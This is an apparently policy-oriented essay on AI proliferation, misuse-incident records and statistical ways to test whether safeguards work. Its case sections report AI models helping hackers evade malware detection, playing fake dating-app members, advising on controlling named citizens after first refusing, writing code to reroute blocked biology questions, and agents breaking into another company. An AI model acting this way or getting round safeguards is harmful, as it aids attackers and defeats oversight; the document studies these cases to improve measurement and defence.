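The US government considered a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

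The report on the House Homeland Security Committee's website (2026) concludes that such use is already widespread and hard to track. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. Models may be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

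The chairmen also write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. This claim is a little stronger than the measurements support, since Epoch AI had just estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. But a six-month gap was never very safe, and shortening it to five months would not change the problem much.

They recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. This may well reduce dependence on China, but it wouldn't reduce misuse, because criminals can ignore the rules for federal contractors and American open models can't be recalled either.

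### The falling cost of rebuilding

Even if governments persuaded every developer to stop publishing dangerous weights, and nobody stole any, dangerous capabilities would eventually spread because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to build a model from scratch.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training computation, F:

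C = *k* log F + *b*

Here log is the natural logarithm, *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need 10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years and 10²⁶ / 6⁴ ≈ 7.7 × 10²² in four. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft agreement would leave unregistered has 16 chips. Each chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, for a total of 6.4 × 10¹⁵. Training the model on that cluster would take about 500 years with today's methods, 14 years with those available in two years, and 140 days with those available in four.

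The result depends heavily on the rate. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The table also includes the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | 16 chips, methods of two years from now | 16 chips, methods of four years from now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 years | 500 years |
| Threefold | 55 years | 6 years |
| Sixfold | 14 years | 140 days |
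| Fiftyfold | 72 days | Under an hour |

The last entry is absurd, and nobody should expect a fiftyfold rate to last four years. Even the sixfold calculation assumes that progress continues at the same pace, helps small training runs as much as large ones and, above all, spreads to everyone. But the leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and an agreement that banned some research would slow the discovery of new ones. The calculation also leaves out the data, skilled staff and failed experiments that a developer needs, and assumes that 16 chips have enough memory for the job.

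Other omissions make the calculation overestimate how long controls would last. It doesn't account for faster chips, and Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which can be cheaper to build. A secret project might also have more than 16 chips. With 1,000 chips, the same calculation gives about 80 days using the methods of two years from now, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure intelligence services could find that many chips.

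Actual models have followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI lists GPT-5, from August 2025, with a capability score of 150 and an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ training operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, under a tenth as many. The GPT-5 compute estimate is speculative, and Moonshot may have benefited from other companies' models, but an attacker could benefit from the reduction whatever its cause.

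A fixed computing threshold would weaken in the same way. At the sixfold rate, the computation needed to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the MIRI agreement's ban at 10²⁴ after about two and a half years, and below its approval threshold of 10²² after about five. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would then have to find and inspect ever smaller clusters, including many used for ordinary work.

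Controls on proliferation therefore provide only temporary safety. It may last only a few months if someone publishes a comparable model, and perhaps a few years if nobody does and the chip controls work. Preparing for the capability, which some people favour over restricting it, also takes time, and in biology it may take years. An official who relaxes a limit because proliferation is under control should estimate how long that will last and check that vaccines, software repairs and other defences will be ready before it ends.

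## What do the records of AI misuse incidents show?

An official would also want to know how much misuse is already happening and whether it falls when controls improve, but nobody has a complete count. AI companies report some of the misuse they catch. The non-profit AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collect news stories about AI incidents. Police forces and insurers have better records of losses, but these seldom show whether the criminal used AI.

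| Record | Who reports | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company threat reports | The AI company | Selected operations, or banned accounts | Rivals' models, downloaded models, and users the company failed to notice |
| AI Incident Database | Members of the public and editors | Published accounts of harm or near harm | Anything that nobody published |
| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | Events that the software classes as incidents or hazards | Anything the press ignored or the software misread |
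| Police statistics | Victims | Offences such as fraud and hacking | The part AI played, which victims rarely know |
| Insurance claims | Policyholders | Losses that a policy covers | Uninsured victims, and details that don't affect the payout |

### What the companies can see

The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and distillation. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical. The number of cases is therefore very weak evidence of how common misuse is.

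The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as WDBO noted, which gave it reasons to advertise its vigilance and leave out its worst failures. It did include some failures, such as a case in which Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese police operation but, after further prompting, gave advice on controlling ten named citizens.

Only one of the cases, which involved distillation, used Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This may show that the safeguards on those models work, but it doesn't show that they reduced misuse overall. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used Anthropic's weakest models because filters blocked that work on the better ones. The weaker models helped much less, so the filters did some good. But a count of misuse on the newest model alone would not have included this case.

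Anthropic has published one larger count, of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 percent of them, or about 560, had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Banned accounts are not a count of incidents, because one group may open thousands of accounts and another may not need any of its own. For example, a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 worked for a month entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to be the customers'.

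OpenAI's reports are also collections of cases. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), describes one Russian and one Iranian propaganda operation. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), OpenAI pointed out that attackers may use different models at different stages. Each developer then sees only a fragment, which may look harmless.

Google sees a wider range of misuse because it owns Mandiant, a firm that companies call in after a break-in. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's own Gemini. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes its main finding. Investigators examined a server where the hackers kept their tools and stolen data, and found a system that looked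 for flaws, wrote attacks and carried them out with no human involved. Some of the models it used ran on the hackers' own computers, so no AI company could have found that part of the operation in its customer logs.

Anthropic's report is also one of the few records of proliferation. In it, Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of distilling Claude, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. At the peak, over 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Anthropic says that Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards made the results poor, and switched to a rival American company's model. Anthropic competes with all these companies, and outsiders can't check its logs.

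### Four cases

The best-documented state-linked case is a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. Claude helped them build and run their phishing operation, carried out parts of the break-ins under their direction, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected their malware, AI agents altered it until it evaded detection.

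Anthropic based its attribution on an operator's language, methods and choice of targets. Microsoft had independently described part of the operation in July 2026, which makes this case more reliable than most. Anthropic cut off the hackers' access and says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

Criminals use AI in much the same way. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude to automate almost every stage of an attack. Claude helped decide which data to steal and worked out ransoms from the victims' financial records. The 2026 report describes several hackers whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking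 data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Some of these hackers also stole their victims' AI access keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic linked the hackers by comparing their methods and aims, banned their accounts, and contacted governments and victims.

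The third case is a fraud that was hard to see in any single conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the "members" were Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 fake members exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 real users, who had to pay to keep talking. The studio hired some real people for video calls. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, so Claude almost always played along, even when users disclosed serious illness. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to Apple, Google and the AI companies whose models the studio had used for other jobs.

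The last case began in May 2026, when an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can be legitimate, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute, so Anthropic's staff investigated. They found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

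Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the platform's relay networks, and told other AI companies and the authorities. The operator was back within days, and the platform then began sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. Claude had written most of the code for this, because the operator had described the job as fixing excessive refusals.

An account ban can also come too late. An independent consultant used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a surveillance system designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account. A company may therefore describe an operation as "disrupted" when the people behind it have only lost access to one supplier.

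### What counts as an incident

If an incident requires actual harm, the thefts by the suspected ShinyHunters hackers qualify, but the blocked grant application does not. The application may not be a near miss either, since Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm. The data theft from the software provider could be counted as one incident or about 200, and the dating fraud as one operation, 20 apps or 25,000 victims. Each way of counting is reasonable, but an official who switched between them could make misuse appear to rise or fall enormously.

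The OECD monitor makes other mistakes because software classifies its entries. Its entry for the Sanders and Casar bill, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development*, labels the announcement an "AI Hazard", meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and lists the type of harm as "Physical (death)". The bill was an attempt to prevent such harm. Anyone who used the monitor to count potentially deadly hazards would include this bill, and the total could rise whenever politicians responded to the danger.

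The entry classifies a bill as a hazard. The monitor has a more suitable category, "Complementary Information", but the entry's AI-generated explanation rules it out. The explanation also describes OpenAI's summer security incident as an internal breach with no reported harm, although OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. The OECD warns readers not to present the monitor's information as the OECD's official view.

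The AI Incident Database relies more on human judgement, with editors who group news reports about the same event to reduce double counting. But they depend on what people publish and submit, so the database probably contains far more reports of deepfakes of famous people than of thefts that a company settled quietly. Its total can also rise because journalists have become more interested in AI.

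Even if every incident were classified correctly, we still wouldn't know how much AI contributed. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a remark by John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group. If he is right, and every attack in which the hacker used AI counts as an AI incident, then every cyberattack will soon count as one, including those in which the attackers used a chatbot only to correct their spelling.

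In propaganda operations, the amount of AI output is a poor measure of harm. Researchers rate these operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far the material spreads. A French advertising agency used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, but almost nobody engaged with them, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two. The operators of a Russian campaign mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their boss, but OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

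The operators also used ChatGPT for forged documents and audio scripts, and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, quotes OpenAI as saying that both operations closely resembled those of the pre-AI age. A useful record would therefore rate the harm separately from the model's contribution to it.

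### Duties to report

Lawmakers have begun to require reports, so that the public doesn't have to depend on what companies volunteer.

| Rule | Status | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
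| US Senate bill of July 2026 | Proposed | 15 days |

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, and misuse counts only if it causes a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic could probably have left all four of the cases above unreported without breaking this law.

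An official who relied on California's reports might see zero incidents for years while ordinary misuse grew steadily. Leaving out ordinary misuse would be reasonable if the only aim were to prevent catastrophes, but the reports would count a catastrophe only after it had happened, whereas near misses would give earlier warning.

The EU code covers proliferation better. A company that signed it has five days to report a serious security breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, not to the public. California's emergency office will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, but these may leave out the details an assessor needs to compare one year with the next.

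These duties also depend on what a company notices. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its users less, or publishes its model's weights, will have less to report. Reports from victims and from firms that investigate break-ins could fill part of this gap, as Google's November findings did.

The sponsors of the state laws don't expect legislation to keep up. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on companies to agree immediately on a way to pace development that third parties could verify.

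A US-China hotline for AI incidents might prevent a war. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power station from an American server, a call could help persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered the attack. But the hotline would not help anyone count incidents unless the two governments kept a shared log and let assessors read it.

### Is misuse increasing?

The records are fairly good evidence that hackers are leaving more of the work to AI. In October 2025 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described attackers who mostly added AI to their existing methods. The following month Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a Chinese state-sponsored operation detected in September 2025.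 By September 2026 Anthropic was finding the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. The fully automated attack reported by Google followed in November.

Google has also reported the first zero-day attack that it believes someone developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. The attacker planned to use the attack widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding the flaw first, in which case the incident was a near miss.

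These first cases show what attackers can now do, but not how often they do it. They also come from companies that are looking harder for misuse than before. Anthropic's new cases involving conventional weapons, for example, could reflect more weapons work by its users, a new team searching for it, or both.

Google's counts of zero-days are the most suggestive numbers. Otto reports an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. AI is a plausible cause of this large increase. But the figures cover all zero-days, whether or not the attackers used AI, and defenders who search with AI may be catching more of them. A single month is also a weak basis for a trend. Counts of attempted attacks would be even less reliable. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared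 within days. Most were probably AI-written and did not work.

The data do not show how much total harm from misuse has grown, or how much of it AI caused. They show even less about biology. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not regard its biology cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. Anthropic could repeat the same search every month, which would be a better basis for measuring a trend than another collection of striking cases.

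## How can the effect of controls be measured against incidents?

If Anthropic did repeat its search every month and found fewer worrying projects after introducing a new filter, the filter might be the reason. The researchers might also have moved to another company's model or learned to disguise their questions, or Anthropic's staff might have searched less carefully. An official would need a way to tell these explanations apart before crediting the filter.

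### What a falling count can mean

A record contains only the incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down. The share of real incidents that get that far is the detection rate, so

recorded incidents = real incidents × detection rate.

Real incidents depend on how much people use AI, how often they try to do serious harm with it, and how often they succeed despite the controls:

real incidents = use × harmful attempts per unit of use × share of attempts that succeed.

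The number of recorded misuse incidents depends on how many attempts are made, what share succeed, and what share of those are detected. Better controls should reduce the share that succeed and may discourage some attempts. But a lower detection rate also reduces the recorded count, and a rise in one factor can hide a fall in another. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates reporting, exposure (the opportunity for harm to occur) and harm per unit of exposure.

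In the following invented example, a new control takes effect between the two years.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 14 | −30% |
| Use of AI | 1 | 2 | Doubled |
| Recorded incidents per unit of use | 20 | 7 | −65% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% | Halved |
| Real incidents | 33 | 47 | +40% |
| Real incidents per unit of use | 33 | 23 | −30% |

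The fall from 20 to 14 could easily be chance. If the yearly rate had not changed, 14 or fewer of the 34 incidents would fall in the second year about 20 percent of the time. The fall per unit of use is much harder to explain by chance. If incidents had grown in proportion to use, about 23 of the 34 would have come in the second year, and the chance of getting 14 or fewer would have been about 1 in 500.

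Both calculations treat incidents as independent, which they often aren't. If one gang was behind six of the first year's 20 incidents, its arrest would account for the whole fall in the raw count.

The detection rate also halved, perhaps because attackers moved to downloaded models that nobody monitors. Real incidents therefore rose from about 33 to 47, and incidents per unit of use fell by only 30 percent. That fall could also be chance. With use doubled and detection halved, about 20 recorded incidents would be expected even if the control did nothing, so 14 is no more surprising than it was in the raw count. If the detection rate had dropped to 21 percent, incidents per unit of use would not have fallen at all.

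Use may also be the wrong thing to divide by, because the number of students writing essays with AI can double without the number of criminals doubling. If the number of harmful attempts had stayed the same, the rise from 33 to 47 would mean that attackers succeeded about 40 percent more often and the controls had got worse. The records therefore fit either a moderate improvement or a serious deterioration, and the official can't tell which without knowing how many harmful attempts there were.

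### Finding something to divide by

Dividing incidents by use works well for driverless cars. American companies must report their crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Someone looking only at the count would have thought the cars were becoming more dangerous.

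Misuse has no standard measure of exposure comparable to miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues tried the same method on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms but declined to give an answer. In data collected by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall among large firms probably reflects noise and changes in who contributed data. If regulators had introduced an AI control for large banks that year, they could have mistakenly credited it with the 57 percent fall in breaches.

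Attackers don't declare their attempts, and victims seldom report failed ones. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless think even a crude estimate of how many people attackers target would be more useful than a precise count of everyone who might be a target.

The number of fraud complaints depends heavily on victims' willingness to report. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose by about half, from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which only about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. If that share had risen to 7.2 percent, complaints would also have gone up by half, without any additional fraud.

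Late reports also make recent months look better than they were. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. An official who used such a database to judge a control after six months might see an improvement even if the control had not worked.

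Public-health agencies face the same difficulty in an epidemic, and they use past delays to correct recent counts. Abraham and colleagues adapt this method to AI and add corrections for use and media attention. They conclude that statistical models are inadequate on their own, and that experts should use them as one input when judging whether a type of harm is spreading or under control.

### Estimating the detection rate

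The detection rate is harder to measure than the amount of use because it depends on incidents nobody knows about. One solution is to create test cases. Outside testers could open 100 accounts with an AI company and use them for harmless imitations of known kinds of misuse, without telling the staff who look for it. If the company caught 30, its detection rate would be about 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 22 to 40 percent. With 14 recorded incidents, the estimated true total would then be between 35 and 64, and allowing for chance in the 14 would widen that range.

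This method measures how well the company catches the kinds of misuse that testers thought to imitate. Real attackers may be better at hiding, so the true detection rate may be lower. The method also covers only the company's own detection, so a record that includes incidents from police reports or the news needs a separate estimate for those sources.

Companies increasingly use AI to look for problems, and an AI monitor can miss most of them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that checked the work of customer-service-style agents handling transactions, and puts the share of failure patterns it caught at about 18 to 22 percent. The study corrects for this with a standard formula from epidemiology:

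true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real problems the judge catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. With a sensitivity of 20 percent and no false alarms, a reported rate of 10 percent means a true rate of 0.10 / 0.20, or 50 percent. Across the study's assumptions, the true rate ranges from 29 to 56 percent. When the judge reports no failures, its result can't put any limit on the true rate unless people independently check some of the work.

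For rare events, false alarms matter as much as misses. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested programs that look for AI agents taken over by an attacker. When 2 percent of the agents' runs involved an attack, one detector produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. If it caught 80 percent of attacks, its design target, 1,000 runs with 20 attacks would produce 16 true alerts and about 195 false ones. If a control then halved the number of attacks, total alerts would fall only from about 211 to 205, and an official who used alerts to measure misuse would hardly notice the change.

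A company can avoid depending on alerts by taking a random sample of all its conversations and having reviewers label them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a version of this for online platforms, in which a language model labels the sample and analysts correct for its errors. The correction is essential when violations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the model wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, about 10 of every 11 flagged conversations will be harmless.

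### What two incomplete lists can show

Another way to estimate unseen incidents comes from biology. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture, and it also works with lists of incidents.

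Suppose that AI companies know of 60 hacking operations in a year, firms that investigate break-ins know of 40, and 20 operations are on both lists. The AI companies caught half of the investigators' cases, so if that is typical they caught half of all cases. The total is

60 × 40 / 20 = 120.

The two lists together contain 80 different operations, which leaves 40 that nobody recorded.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a more elaborate version on AI agents, whose logs often lose records. Theodoro repeatedly shut down parts of the logging system while the agents' recorded sessions replayed, and a separate ledger gave the true number of actions. When the estimate used two activity logs and a record of what the agents had changed, the 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 usable runs. With the logs alone, it contained the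 true number in only 10.

The method can also fail without warning. In one set of simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third record could not show. The interval then contained the true value only 19 percent of the time, though it was barely wider than before. Misuse records are likely to have this problem, because skilled spies will often evade both the AI company and the victim's security team, while clumsy criminals get caught by both. If that raised the overlap in the example from 20 operations to 30, the estimated total would fall to 80 and the estimated number of unseen operations to 10.

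*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) mentions the same bias. It estimates that existing records cover 62 to 81 percent of deaths, leaving roughly 6,200 to 15,700 unrecorded, and explains that estimates of the hidden number tend to be too low when the lists are linked. An assessor of AI misuse should probably treat such an estimate as a minimum too.

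Anyone comparing the lists also has to recognize reliably when the same operation appears on more than one. In October 2025, OpenAI confirmed that a group it had disrupted was the one Anthropic had recently reported, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Companies would have to make such matches routinely, which would require sharing account details, internet addresses or other identifiers. When Theodoro had no exact identifier and matched records by what an action did, the interval contained the true value only 40 percent of the time in one of two test environments.

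### Disasters are too rare to count

These corrections can't be applied without incidents. There may be none of the kind that most worries supporters of a precondition, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, and a count of zero is much weaker evidence than it seems.

If disasters happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The highest rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a quiet period is the one for which

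e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T.

Doctors use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk of an event that has not yet happened. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can be 95 percent confident only that the risk of death is below 3/300, or 1 percent.

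If people notice only a share *d* of disasters, the limit rises to 3 / (*d* × T).

| Years without a recorded disaster | Highest yearly rate, if nobody misses one | Highest yearly rate, if half go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Two years without a disaster are compatible with an average of 1.5 disasters a year, or three if half go undetected. Nobody would miss a pandemic, but investigators might well fail to find out that AI had helped to start it. Showing that the rate is below one every ten years would take 30 years without a disaster, and the models and attackers would have to stay much the same throughout. Frontier models change every few months, so incident counts cannot establish that a control on catastrophic misuse works.

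Counting each company separately doesn't lower the upper limit on the total disaster rate. Ten companies that each go two years without a disaster have 20 company-years between them, which gives an upper limit of 0.15 disasters per company per year, or 1.5 a year across all ten.

Two years without a disaster can't rule out a rate of 1.5 disasters a year, but they don't suggest that rate is likely, so these limits are not estimates. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that treating the limit as a frequency can make side effects that nobody saw in trials look more common than they are. But it also reports that regulators advise against calculating a frequency from the number of reports that doctors and patients voluntarily send in. Public databases of AI incidents collect reports in roughly the same way.

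An official could take other evidence into account, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends for events that have not happened yet. Suppose the official starts with an estimate of one disaster every ten years and gives it about as much weight as ten years of records containing one disaster. After two years without a disaster, the estimate falls to one every 12 years, or from 0.1 a year to 0.083. This is a small change, so the new estimate still depends almost entirely on the evidence behind the first one, such as uplift trials and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

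What a count of zero incidents means also depends on how hard anyone looked for them. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99 percent of residents say that nobody has burgled them with one where 10 percent say so and the rest don't answer. Burglary is rare in the first city but could be common in the second. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers who are told a drug had no serious side effects should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

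Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, but this is limited evidence that none occurred, because the company has not published a detection rate or the number of people who tried. The same finding for an open-weight model would be even weaker evidence, because no company can monitor the people who downloaded it.

### Near misses and repeated attacks

Other industries where disasters are rare learn from the events that can lead to them. American nuclear plants must report many of these events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, even when there was little chance of harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of an operator that notified the commission in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment, a backup barrier against radiation leaks, had stopped working for eight hours. The nearest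 equivalent in AI is probably the period when Anthropic's biological filters were off on its contractors' platforms. An official could count such failures without waiting for someone to exploit one.

Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than disasters. A fall from 200 near misses a year to 100 is very unlikely to happen by chance, whereas a fall from one disaster a year to none easily could. But near misses predict disasters only if the two rise and fall together, and they might not if a company fixes the small failures that make up most of its reports but leaves a rarer, more dangerous one alone.

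A successful control can also increase the number of near misses, since an attack it stops at the last moment may count as one. Recording how far each attempt got would therefore be a better measure. If 40 of 200 known attempts got past the filters last year and 10 of 200 did this year, the filters have probably improved.

People also have to be willing to report their own mistakes. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aviation, which has a mature confidential reporting system, with healthcare AI and content moderation, where reporting practices are less standardised. NASA runs the American aviation reporting system, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations deploying AI give staff easy, protected ways to report near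 misses, and use the reports to change their tests and policies.

Officials can test the safeguards without waiting for real attackers. They can pay outside testers to attack the safeguards every month, with the same budget and goals, and record how much time and money each success takes. The rule of three is more helpful here than when counting years without an incident, because testers can make 300 attempts in a month. If all 300 failed, the success rate for attempts of that kind would probably be below 1 percent, which is still not very low if attackers can keep trying.

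Such tests measure the strength of safeguards, but don't show how many attackers there are or what they do after a failed attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in an update on technical safeguards, noted important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice. Tests and incident records are most useful together. A fall in recorded incidents is much more convincing if testers also find the safeguards much harder to defeat and planted accounts show that detection hasn't dropped.

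### Did the control cause the fall?

Even a real fall in incidents may have another cause, such as a police operation or a new security product. The best way to find out whether a control caused the fall is to introduce it in stages. A company could first apply a new filter to a randomly chosen half of its accounts and compare the two halves for three months. Police operations and news coverage would affect both halves alike, so they could not explain a difference in incidents between them.

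The company would need roughly 70 incidents across the two groups to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a control that halves misuse. That may be possible for phishing, but not for biological weapons. Leaving half the accounts without a finished filter is also hard to justify, unless the company has to introduce it gradually anyway. And if attackers move their work to unprotected accounts, the filter will look more effective than it is, because their incidents shift from one group's count to the other's.

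If a control isn't introduced in stages, an official might compare companies that have it with companies that don't, but those companies also differ in how much they disclose. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of public reports about AI agents, warns that companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it, and that people seldom report controls that worked. Its counts therefore can't show which supplier is riskier or whether a control is effective. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, cautions that media-based databases may miss a larger share of incidents at companies that get less press coverage.

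Outside tests allow a fairer comparison because the testers can treat every company alike. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of several companies' models in *AI Security Leaderboard* and found that the cost of defeating them varied more than a hundredfold. Where they found no reliable way to defeat the safeguards, they could give only a lower bound. With differences that large, a company with few known incidents could easily have much weaker safeguards than one with many.

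### Attackers who go elsewhere

Attackers who find one model too restrictive can use another. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can make a control look much more effective than it is. ReliaQuest's *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026) reports that criminals on online forums complain about the guardrails on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, and increasingly prefer open-weight models such as Qwen and Mistral. ReliaQuest sells security services, but its account is consistent with what Google found: hackers who ran some of their models on their own computers.

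Suppose a new filter reduces actual incidents on one company's model from 30 to 10, but 15 of the 20 blocked operations continue with downloaded models. Total incidents then fall by only 17 percent, from 30 to 25. If the company detects 60 percent of misuse on its own model, while investigators link only 10 percent of the displaced operations to AI, recorded incidents fall by 58 percent, from 18 to about 7.5.

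Displacing attackers to another model still does some good if that model is less capable. But UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, so a hacker who switched to the best open-weight model of June 2026 might not have lost much capability, though an attacker who needs the very best model loses more.

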